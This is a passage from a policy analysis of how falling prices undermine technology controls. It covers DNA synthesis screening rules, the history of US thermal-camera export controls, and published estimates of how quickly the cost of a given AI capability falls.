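The most common argument is about the cost of screening. CFG argues that synthesis keeps getting cheaper while a provider's fixed screening costs do not, which burdens small companies most and tempts them to skip screening. Suppose that checking an order costs $5 and the customer wants a gene of 1,500 base pairs. The check costs 1% of the order's price at $0.34 per base pair, 2% at $0.15 and 5% at $0.07. At a tenth of today's lowest advertised price, it would cost almost half.

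That last figure is a long way off. At the rates in the table, the share doubles only every five to ten years, and even at the faster rate the lowest price takes 17 years to fall tenfold. Providers can also spread the fixed costs of screening over more orders, and free screening software exists. The time staff spend on flagged orders and unfamiliar customers is harder to reduce. CFG gives no figures for what screening costs, so readers can't tell from it whether $5 is too high or too low.

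The companies' behaviour suggests that the expense of screening matters. In June 2026 the heads of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too. Unlike the computer makers who lobbied for looser limits, a DNA company that already screens gains from a compulsory rule, because rivals that don't screen would have to take on the same expense.

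Carlson's history suggests that lower prices reduce the number of providers, rather than bringing in more and smaller ones that would be harder to supervise. Most of the companies that once sold gene synthesis as a service have closed or become part of other businesses, which he attributes to low prices. The industry has spread across countries, though, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's providers at about 34%. This is another case of foreign availability, since one lax supplier abroad can undo the work of many careful ones, whatever DNA costs.

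Some providers screen badly. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether companies would notice orders for genetic material from a dangerous virus. Only one of 38 providers flagged the order, CFG reports. That is alarming for a control that relies on each seller to screen voluntarily, but the test covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether falling prices had made screening worse.

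Benchtop synthesizers are the clearest threat to the screening of DNA orders because they make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. CFG puts the price of one model, DNA Script's Syntax, at $200,000. Even without counting the chemicals the machine uses, the same money buys 1.3 to 2.9 million base pairs at advertised mail-order prices, or roughly 900 to 1,900 genes of 1,500 base pairs. As mail-order prices fall, a machine becomes harder to justify on cost, and laboratories that buy one are mostly paying to get their DNA the next day instead of weeks later.

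Cheaper synthesis machines would speed up the shift away from DNA providers, but there is no price history for them. Carlson's productivity curve for synthesis instruments stops in 2008 because he could find no performance figures for newer ones. The machines do let laboratories make DNA without a provider, but the available figures don't show how many laboratories use them or how fast their price is falling.

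### The rules in December 2026

For most of this history, American screening rules were voluntary. The health department issued its first comprehensive guidance in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The 2023 update also asked makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers to build in screening. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, the concern behind the guidance is that people with bad intentions could buy or make sequences they should not have.

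In April 2024, the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. Under its framework, summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, laboratories with government grants could buy DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from sellers that screened. The definition of a dangerous sequence was due to widen on October 13, 2026. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, providers would then have to look for sequences known to cause disease or toxicity, even if those sequences did not come from a pathogen on a government list.

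In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within about three months, but they took 18. In the meantime, on October 2, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the stricter definition was days from taking effect and officials had still not issued the guidance they had promised to go with it.

The replacement came on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, describes its main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more bases with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, verify its customers,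 report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A new benchtop machine must not run a job unless verified software has authorised it, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

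Biologists and security experts gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA qualified praise. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, relays their comments to the journal Science. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried that the policy covers only newly made benchtop machines, while many are already in use. It encourages manufacturers to take old machines back but doesn't oblige them to. Like the lithography machines that Chinese chipmakers bought early, the old machines will stay useful for years after the rule begins.

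The policy also doesn't cover anyone without federal funding. NTI notes that companies selling only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would close this gap. Neither had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI is already asking for a single combined law early in the next Congress.

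| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | nobody | voluntary |
| US framework, April 2024 | recipients of federal research money | replaced in November 2026 |
| US policy, November 2026 | recipients of federal life-science money | in phases until October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | private buyers' suppliers as well | pending |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | nobody | voluntary, with the option to legislate |
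| EU Biotech Act | all providers and customers in the EU | proposed in December 2025, still a proposal in August 2026 |

The European proposal goes furthest. According to CFG, providers would have to check customers and their need for an order, screen sequences and report suspected misuse, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Member states could fine offenders up to 5% of their worldwide annual turnover. Until the proposal becomes law, the main European control is on exports of synthesis machines, which doesn't cover their use inside the EU.

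Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects US screening rules to affect suppliers in other countries. Foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet the US standard, and once they have paid for screening they may apply it to all their customers. This works only for suppliers that value the American market, so it is least useful against small providers that sell only in their own countries.

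### Keeping the software current

US officials must review the November policy at least every four years. At the rates since 2014, DNA prices would fall 24 to 41% in that time, which is slow enough for the reviews to keep up. Threats to the software change faster. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft tested whether four screening programs would recognise versions of 72 hazardous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. The programs missed many at first. Detection rose to about 97% after several of the developers improved their programs, CFG reports.

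The test was run entirely on computers. The researchers didn't show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful, and the screening companies sent out their fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The outcome was good, but it depended on friendly researchers finding the gap. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the software itself, and both tasks depend on the same uncertain funding. The European proposal would let the Commission update its list without a new law.

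Some of the strongest supporters of screening now acknowledge that it may not last. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on screening, wants more than 80% of DNA providers and benchtop manufacturers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, its staff members Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) report that technical advances over the previous six months had already forced them to change their strategy. They list advances in laboratory methods and AI, but not cheaper DNA. They acknowledge that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

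### Is skill or price the tighter limit?

DNA is a small part of the cost of using it. Carlson described a customer who had bought an enormous amount of synthetic DNA and wanted it ten times cheaper. He argued that the customer really needed DNA working inside a particular organism, and that most of the expense lay in putting it there and testing the result. If DNA makes up a tenth of a project's cost, free DNA would cut that cost by only 10%. The rest goes to equipment and skilled labour.

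The need for tacit knowledge slowed the bomb programs, and it may do the same here. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices to see whether access to AI models would help them do biological work. They found no significant difference on the main endpoint, though a trial of that size could easily miss a modest benefit. The trial did not vary the price of DNA, so it cannot directly compare that limit with the need for tacit knowledge. It does suggest that written advice on demand from AI models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

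How long this remains true depends partly on why it is true. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the RAND Corporation read the transcripts of participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Practice takes a person about as long as it ever did, but developers can correct wrong advice. The participants used models from 2025, and AI has since improved much faster than gene prices have fallen.

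An actor can already afford a single gene with almost no wait, so a further tenfold fall in price would barely change the date when they gain the capability. Anything that shortens the time needed for learning would bring that date forward.

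## What is left to control once thermal cameras are consumer goods?

Export controls on thermal cameras are decades older than the controls on synthetic DNA, which governments are still developing. The US government kept its thermal camera controls long after the cameras had become an ordinary product. A thermal camera makes a picture from the heat that objects give off, so it works in complete darkness and through smoke. The American military paid for much of the work that made these cameras cheap, and until 2009 an American company needed a licence to export one anywhere except Canada. By 2023 Chinese companies were shipping half of the world's thermal imagers.

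### Why removing the cooler mattered

Older thermal sensors detect infrared light directly. At room temperature their own heat drowns out the signal, so the camera needs a cryocooler, a small refrigerator that keeps the sensor very cold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2006), a Commerce Department study of the imaging industry, explains that coolers made cameras more expensive, harder to maintain and easier to damage, and that much of the equipment was made by hand.

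An uncooled camera uses microbolometers instead. Laser Focus World's *Microbolometer arrays enable uncooled infrared camera* (2012) describes each one as a tiny heat-absorbing surface raised above a chip and insulated from its neighbours. Incoming infrared light warms the surface, and a circuit underneath measures the change. A grid of microbolometers, called a focal plane array, forms the picture, and a grid with more of them gives more detail. The camera runs at room temperature, makes no noise and starts at once.

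Uncooled cameras are less sensitive than cooled ones, which matters a great deal to missile designers but very little to firefighters. In 2010, American companies that answered a government survey sold 7,153 cooled cameras and 124,290 uncooled ones in the United States.

### From a secret project to a mass market

Honeywell, an American electronics company, began developing microbolometers in the late 1970s under a Defense Department contract that made the work secret. The government declassified it in 1992, according to Knowmade's *Honeywell Microbolometer Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2015). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had also funded its own program, and its *Uncooled IR detection* credits that program with proving in the late 1980s that practical uncooled sensors were possible.

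Federal funding continued after the secrecy ended. A team that included Honeywell received $9.2 million to cut the cost of uncooled arrays for industrial and military buyers, according to Laser Focus World's *ARPA-sponsored team to develop uncooled focal-plane-array silicon detectors*. By December 1995 Amber, a California company, had used Honeywell's technology to build an array of 320 by 240 elements that was less than an inch square.

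By 2005, civilian uses such as firefighting, search and rescue, and checking machinery for overheating accounted for 53% of sales of uncooled devices. Vision Systems Design's *Yole Développement releases market report on IR imaging and detector technologies* reports that companies sold 1.3 million thermal imagers in 2017, along with 300 million infrared detectors, a count that appears to include much simpler heat sensors. The best-selling American maker, FLIR, owed much of its success to the Lepton, a module small enough for a phone. Carmakers came later, and TechInsights (2026) counts four recent Chinese car models with thermal night vision. It expects rules on automatic braking in poor light to raise demand from 2027.

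Nobody seems to publish a price series for thermal cameras, but sales figures give the average amount that sellers received per unit.

| Year | Products counted | Sales | Units | Average per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | night vision equipment and parts, US companies | $5.4 billion | 310,389 | $17,400 |
| 2010 | the same | $4.6 billion | 498,406 | $9,200 |
| 2016 | uncooled cameras, worldwide | $2.7 billion | almost 900,000 | $3,000 |
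| 2022, as forecast in 2017 | the same | $4.4 billion | up to 1.7 million | $2,600 |

The first pair comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Technology Assessment* (2012) and gives g of about 0.21. It covers everything from goggles to cooled cameras, so the average price fell partly because customers bought more of the cheap products. The second pair comes from the market researcher Yole, quoted in Vision Systems Design's *Uncooled infrared imaging camera market trending upward* (2017), and gives g of only about 0.025. It compares similar products, but one of its figures is a forecast. A tenfold fall would take 11 years at the first rate and more than 90 at the second.

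Even the better pair of prices probably understates the decline that matters for a control. Buyers in 2022 were getting more detail for their money, so the price of a camera with fixed performance fell faster than the average price. The price data are so poor that an official could not have used them to date the end of the control. The date when other countries started making the arrays is much clearer.

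### A licence requirement that stayed ten years too long

Until 1999 the United States was the only producer of uncooled arrays. European and other companies then began making them in volume, and by about 2004 they held roughly 22% of the market, according to figures from the research firm Maxtech International in the 2006 assessment. If the aim was to keep uncooled arrays in American hands, the control was useful for about seven years after declassification.

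The licence requirement stayed in force for another ten years. Meanwhile, companies in the European Union could sell thermal cameras without individual licences to each other and to Japan, Australia and several other countries. Japanese companies had three-year bulk licences, and Chinese companies needed no licence to export civilian models.

American exports of uncooled devices fell from $54.6 million in 2001 to $19.7 million in 2005, while the industry's total exports rose. Five large manufacturers told Commerce that their array plants were running below capacity, so wartime demand at home does not seem to explain the drop. They also said that French and other foreign producers were expanding, and that longer production runs abroad were bringing prices down. Under Wright's law, a control that sends customers to a foreign producer gives that producer sales and also the production experience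 that lowers its costs.

The companies had an obvious interest in blaming the rules, and Commerce admitted that it could not confirm how much market share the controls had cost. Its own numbers are less dramatic than the complaints:

- Ten companies reported losing $50.2 million in sales over five years because of licensing delays and conditions. That was about 4% of their exports.
- Thirteen companies reported refused licences worth $149.8 million, but most of the refused customers were defence ministries, so some of those refusals may be the control doing its job.
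- Only 33 of the 106 companies that suggested improvements asked for changes to export controls.

These figures leave out contracts that companies never bid for because they expected a refusal, and production that moved abroad. Some American companies set up foreign plants to escape the rules, and others bought foreign arrays to put in cameras for American customers. An American company could therefore keep its sales while the United States lost the factory, even though the control was meant to protect a military advantage.

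### The 2009 relaxation and after

In May 2009 the Commerce Department dropped most licence requirements for uncooled cameras going to 36 countries, mainly in Europe, according to the Federal Register (2009). A camera qualified if it had no more than 111,000 elements, just enough for a 384 by 288 array, and ran at 60 frames a second or less, and if the buyer did not plan to build it into another product. Exporters had to report the cameras' serial numbers and buyers twice a year.

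The same rule tightened other controls. It required a licence for any sale that the exporter knew was for a military user, in every country except Canada, and it extended American jurisdiction to foreign weapons that contained these cameras. Commerce justified the changes partly by citing the cameras' "emerging availability" worldwide, ten years after foreign volume production began. A department official, quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009), said the rule would let American companies compete better while the government kept watch over military uses.

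Exports of uncooled cameras for civilian or mixed use rose 68% in 2010. Sales inside the United States also jumped, so recovery from the recession probably explains part of the increase. The department's two assessments differ on how badly American companies had been doing before that, and each side of the debate over the controls could cite one of them. The 2006 study put the American share of world imaging exports at 10.5% in 2001 and 10.8% in 2005. The 2012 study reported a fall from 18.6% in 2002 to 8.2% in 2010, using trade categories that also include other products.

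The government came close to reversing its policy in January 2017. Akin Gump's *International Trade Alert* lists the Commerce Department's proposals, including tighter licensing of the slowest cameras. The State Department, which controls military items, proposed new fixed limits that would have covered uncooled arrays with more than 328,000 elements spaced 14 microns apart or closer.

The National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group, objected in NDIA (2017) that a French company already made such arrays as commercial products. It also claimed that Chinese companies had passed 328,000 elements, at a spacing of 17 microns, four years earlier. Raytron, a leading Chinese maker, says in PR Newswire's *Top 5 Thermal Camera Manufacturers in 2025 Take 88% Market Share* (2025) that its first uncooled detector dates from 2012 and had a spacing of 35 microns. Either another Chinese company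 was well ahead of Raytron, or the association's date is too early.

The limit proposed in 2017 would have become as outdated as the old computer limits. Raytron says it produced an array of 1,920 by 1,080 elements in 2021, which is more than six times as many elements as the 2017 proposal and almost 19 times as many as the limit set in 2009.

### Why the Chinese companies won

Chinese companies were exporting thermal cameras by 2006, and in 2012 American companies named eight Chinese competitors. But China's market share stayed small for years. In 2017 FLIR had 66% of world shipments, the French company ULIS 13% and the American company Seek Thermal 12%, which left at most 9% for everyone else. The warnings American companies gave in 2006 then looked inaccurate, although the companies could argue that the 2009 rule had saved them.

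Chinese companies expanded quickly to supply fever-detection cameras during the Covid-19 pandemic. They kept the customers afterwards and shipped 38% of the world's thermal imagers in 2022, according to Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *China still strong in thermal imaging, report finds*. Their share reached 50% in 2023. Yole Group's *From Challenger to Leader* attributes the rise to a strategy of selling in volume to industrial and consumer buyers, while Western companies kept the security, firefighting and defence markets.

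American export rules probably had little to do with the jump after 2019, since FLIR still dominated the market in 2017, eight years after the 2009 relaxation. Earlier, the rules may have helped French and Israeli array makers grow. According to the 2012 assessment, France licensed exports much more freely than the United States and allowed sales to China.

### Who the remaining rules can stop

The main control on thermal cameras exempts those that run at nine frames a second or less. The limit doesn't affect a building inspector looking for a cold wall, but it is meant to make the cameras less useful for following anything that moves. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.5 metres between frames at nine frames a second, compared with 23 centimetres at 60.

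Slow cameras still need a licence if the exporter knows that they are going to a military user, except in closely allied countries. Commerce removed the requirement for those allies in February 2024, saying it wanted a "level playing field" with foreign competitors (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision of License Requirements of Certain Cameras, Systems, or Related Components*). Nixon Peabody's *BIS issues new controls for specific cameras* (2024) calls the remaining rule a catch-all control. The reporting duty has also shrunk, and by the end of 2024 it applied only to unlicensed exports of more than 100 handheld viewers, such as binoculars, to allied countries other than Australia, Canada and Britain.

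A rule that depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer is hard to enforce on a product that sells by the million. The Stanford researchers had judged computers impossible to track even in far smaller numbers. The frame-rate limit restricts only sellers in countries that apply it, so an army that wants faster cameras can turn to a Chinese supplier. A private buyer inside the United States needs no export licence. The limit probably delays small foreign buyers who depend on Western shops, but it is hard to name anyone else it delays.

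The loss of the control has been most visible in Ukraine, where both sides fly small drones with thermal cameras to find and attack people and vehicles at night. In the 1991 Gulf War, cooled sensors gave American ground forces a major advantage, but DARPA says they were too expensive to give to most troops. Uncooled cameras let other armies catch up, and they are also cheap enough to put on a drone that may not come back.

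Stricter American licensing in the 2010s would not have prevented this, because France, Israel and China were already producing the arrays. Foreign production had begun more than twenty years before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, which gave armies ample time to prepare soldiers for enemies who can see in the dark. Commerce's 2006 study set out to measure the health of the industry, not to advise armies on how to adapt.

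Controls on cooled sensors have a better chance. In 2012 American companies could name only ten foreign makers of cooled arrays, compared with 25 for uncooled ones. The ten were in six countries, five of which belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The sixth, Israel, followed its control lists. At a Commerce advisory meeting that November, recorded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sensors and Instrumentation Technical Advisory Meeting (SITAC)*, an executive of Pacific Advanced Technologies described cooled systems as available worldwide. She was trying to sell them abroad, but she had a point about finished cameras, which 36 foreign companies made. Far fewer companies made the arrays inside, so a control on the arrays could still work, provided France and Israel enforced it too.

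That survey is now fourteen years old, and it covered only the competitors that American companies knew about. The greater threat may come from uncooled arrays. TechInsights reports that Raytron's uncooled sensors, which have a range of up to 300 metres, are replacing cooled ones in vehicles. Cooled sensors remain better at long range and against fast targets, so missiles and aircraft still use them. But as uncooled arrays improve, they can do more of the tasks that used to need cooled sensors, even if China builds no cooled sensors itself.

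## How fast does a given AI capability become cheaper?

For AI, unlike thermal cameras, researchers have published several price series. They report costs falling by a factor of between 1.7 and about 60 a year. If a capability costs a thousand times what an actor can spend, it would become affordable in about 13 years at the slowest rate and in less than two at the fastest. The rates differ mostly because the researchers measured different things. Some tracked the cost of training a model and others the price of using one, and some looked at the leading developers while others looked at whoever caught up with them most cheaply.

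### From money to computing to performance

Pilz and colleagues describe the training of an AI model as two conversions. A developer spends i dollars on computing, and the hardware available at the time turns the money into a compute budget b, counted in operations:

b = H(i).

The developer's algorithms then turn those operations into performance p:

p = A(b).

The performance p that a developer gets from an investment i is p = A(H(i)), where H converts money into computing power and A converts computing power into performance. Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Better chips improve H and better methods improve A, so a given sum buys more performance each year.

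On a graph of performance against spending, the curve moves up and to the left. The leftward move (less money for the same performance) is the access effect, and the upward move (better performance for the same money) is the performance effect.

The paper illustrates both effects with a large developer, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. "Capability X" requires a certain level of model performance, which nobody can afford at first. As the curve moves, the large developer reaches that level first, then the company and finally the individual. By then the large developer has models far beyond Capability X.

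The access effect ends a control on a fixed capability. The performance effect weakens a control that caps spending or training compute, because a developer who stays just below the cap can still build a better model every year.

The cost of reaching a given performance is the number of operations needed multiplied by the price of an operation. In the formula for useful life, g is therefore the rate at which the number of operations falls plus the rate at which the price per operation falls.

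The paper's examples can be used to check this. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a rate of 0.35 a year. The operations needed to train a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a rate of 0.92 a year. Together, these rates add up to 1.27, which implies a 160-fold fall in cost over four years. The actual cost fell at least 200-fold, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

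The large developer keeps its lead only while better performance is still worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending has improved them very little since. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. The access effect keeps bringing other developers closer to the ceiling, but the performance effect no longer moves the leader ahead, so everyone else catches up. A control meant to keep a rival behind the frontier would therefore fail if the task that mattered had a ceiling.

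Large developers have widened the gap by raising their spending much faster than anyone else and keeping more of their methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. A target that can't read about the newest methods has a lower g than the leaders, at least until the methods leak or somebody rediscovers them.

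### How fast training gets cheaper

Hardware accounts for the smaller part of the fall in cost. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows only 1.4-fold a year, and the price of computing takes 6.6 years to fall tenfold. Chips designed for AI have also gained up to tenfold by calculating with less precise numbers, but developers can reduce precision only so far.

Better algorithms have contributed more, but their contribution is much harder to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. Scharre used the same figure in his projections. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It leaves out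 the later training that produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Those models set every new record for capability in the year after October 2024, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

That paper, published by the research institute Epoch AI in December 2025, puts the yearly fall at about sixfold. Its method has three steps:

1. It combines scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability number for each model.
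2. It takes families of models that a developer trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and measures how much capability extra compute adds.
3. It subtracts that contribution from the progress of the leading models, and credits the rest to better algorithms.

The second step is the weak one because only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The estimated yearly fall is fivefold using the first Llama family alone, fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. Allowing for error within each family as well widens the range to between no fall and fiftyfold. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but reports no good reason to drop it.

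Progress in algorithms may not be smooth either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. Most of the remainder came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text developers train it on. If gains come mainly from rare changes like these, an average rate is a poor guide to any particular year. A control could hold for longer than expected and then face several years' worth of typical progress at once.

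In the same experiments, algorithms had improved less at smaller scales. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, they had improved only about twentyfold, less than hardware had over the same period. An actor with very little compute may therefore benefit less from new methods than the leading developers do. It is unclear how far this holds for the much larger models that governments worry about.

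### Why followers move faster than leaders

The sixfold estimate concerns the leading developers. It excludes distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a stronger model, because their training compute understates what went into them. That is reasonable for a study of how algorithms improve, but the actors a control targets are usually trying to match a capability that others have already reached, and they can use existing models to train new ones. They also know that the capability is possible, and often roughly how the first developer reached it.

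A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, measured this kind of catching up. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher identified the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, and fitted a trend to those records. The training compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median level, and nearly 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to levels with more data.

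Estimates for single levels ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, so the method is very sensitive to individual models. It is also biased, because underestimating a model's compute creates a false record, while overestimating it usually changes nothing. The researcher's overall estimate was about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

The figures also leave out the compute used to run a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out about seven and a half months after the company's much larger Qwen2.5-72B and outscored it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length and uses so many more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) that its answers cost more, which offsets part of the saving in training.

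For a control on a fixed capability, the catch-up rate matters more, because the control fails when the cheapest competent follower reaches that capability. The 2.7-fold figure covers one stage of training and was measured before reasoning models existed, so a government that plans with it will probably overestimate how long its control will last.

### How fast using a model gets cheaper

Most people who use an AI model never train one and instead pay a developer or cloud company for each token. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price then available. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year. Across all models,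 prices fell only about half as fast.

Prices can fall because technology improves or because sellers compete harder. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking only at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition keeps the price close to the cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they found that prices still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms. That is close to the 2.7-fold estimate for pre-training, although the two studies measure different things.

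Prices also fell at very different rates. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology written for people with doctorates, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range. Software engineering had only 21 data points, too few to rule out zero progress.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives a more recent and higher estimate. It found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) calculates that this is four times as fast as the decline in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the decline in the cost of lithium batteries.

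The most often quoted example from this work is a price drop much faster than the average. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 in mid-2026. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the drop at 725-fold in under 18 months, which is about eightyfold a year.

Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper's account of the study, reports that the price fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and fivefold a year. If the rate declined steadily between those points, the price would drop about 37-fold in the first year and ninefold in the second. A control that relied on the price of use would then weaken most at the beginning, while a government was still writing the rule. On some tests the price stayed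 flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the data begin in 2023, so any claim about earlier years is an extrapolation.

### An index that finds a much slower fall

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, uses the methods that statistical agencies apply to computers and other fast-improving products. It matches 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores to measure how the price of a token changes at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of about 1.7 annually.

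The prices of individual models fell only 7% a year. Nearly all of the fall in the index came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but sold for about the same price, so the index fell in steps. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Part of the gap between 1.7-fold and thirteenfold comes from which models' prices each study follows. Zhu averages prices across every model on the market, while Roodman follows the cheapest model that is good enough. A small group with one purpose would also pick the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman's approach is better suited to studying controls. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed capability, the price still fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year.

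The estimated rate also depends on the unit priced. Zhu's main index tracks the price per token and Roodman's study tracks the price per answer, so a model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer looks cheaper only in Roodman's. Zhu has prices per completed task for only 14 of the 87 models that set Roodman's trend, and concludes that the index cannot test that trend.

Zhu estimated the price of a completed task, but the November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the first version's result for this price because the data do not establish it. Its three series show a rise from April 2025, a steeper rise from September 2025 and a fall from March 2026, and the margin of error for each includes zero change. Zhu had only one count of each model's tokens, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

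Zhu's work raises a doubt about all the estimates based on benchmarks. If a developer's training data includes the questions from a test, the model's score overstates its ability. Six of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check showed signs consistent with this. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but slowed the estimated fall in price from 40% a year to 29% by Zhu's main method. By the other two methods, the logarithmic rate more than halved. The six benchmarks had exaggerated how much better some models were than others.

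The table puts the estimates side by side.

| What gets cheaper | Source | Yearly fall | g | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Pilz and colleagues | 1.4-fold | 0.35 | 6.6 years |
| Pre-training, in operations | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 2.3 years |
| Training at the frontier, in operations | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1.8 | 1.3 years |
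| Catching up, in operations | Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher | 16- to 60-fold | 2.8 to 4.1 | 7 to 10 months |
| Running a model at a given score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 1.6 to 2.3 | 12 to 17 months |
| Running a model at a given score | Roodman | 13-fold | 2.6 | 11 months |
| Tokens at constant capability, all models | Zhu | 1.7-fold | 0.51 | 4.5 years |

The three training estimates that count operations leave out the falling price of hardware. Including it raises the 2.7-fold estimate to about 3.8-fold and the sixfold estimate to about 8.5-fold. The prices for running a model already reflect cheaper hardware.

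### Why the bills keep rising

Companies' AI bills are going up even though any given capability is getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on the newest models had stayed flat or increased, and that some models cost thousands of dollars to test on software engineering. The best models are larger and reason for longer. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that spending more on running a reasoning model improves its performance on many tasks, while any level of performance it has already reached soon gets cheaper.

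The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that much recent progress depends on this longer reasoning, so new capabilities will keep being expensive to run when they first appear. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* partly supports this view. According to the paper, paying for more thinking often seems more efficient than further training for tasks that a model can solve by thinking longer. But the paper also suggests that training reasoning models has probably become much more efficient since the first ones appeared.

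If Ord is right, high running costs give a control some extra time at the start, because a poor actor with a copy of the newest model might still be unable to afford its best work. The extra time may be short. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that leading models cost about 3% as much as a human worker on the longest tasks they complete with a 50% success rate, and that this share has not risen as the tasks got longer. That cost would deter a hobbyist, but hardly anyone who could otherwise hire skilled staff.

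Chips are also becoming better suited to running models. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The price of an operation therefore understates how fast agents are getting cheaper to run, unless the better-suited chips cost correspondingly more.

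### Models that anyone can download

An actor who can download a good enough open-weight model pays only to run it. The important measure is then the lag between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

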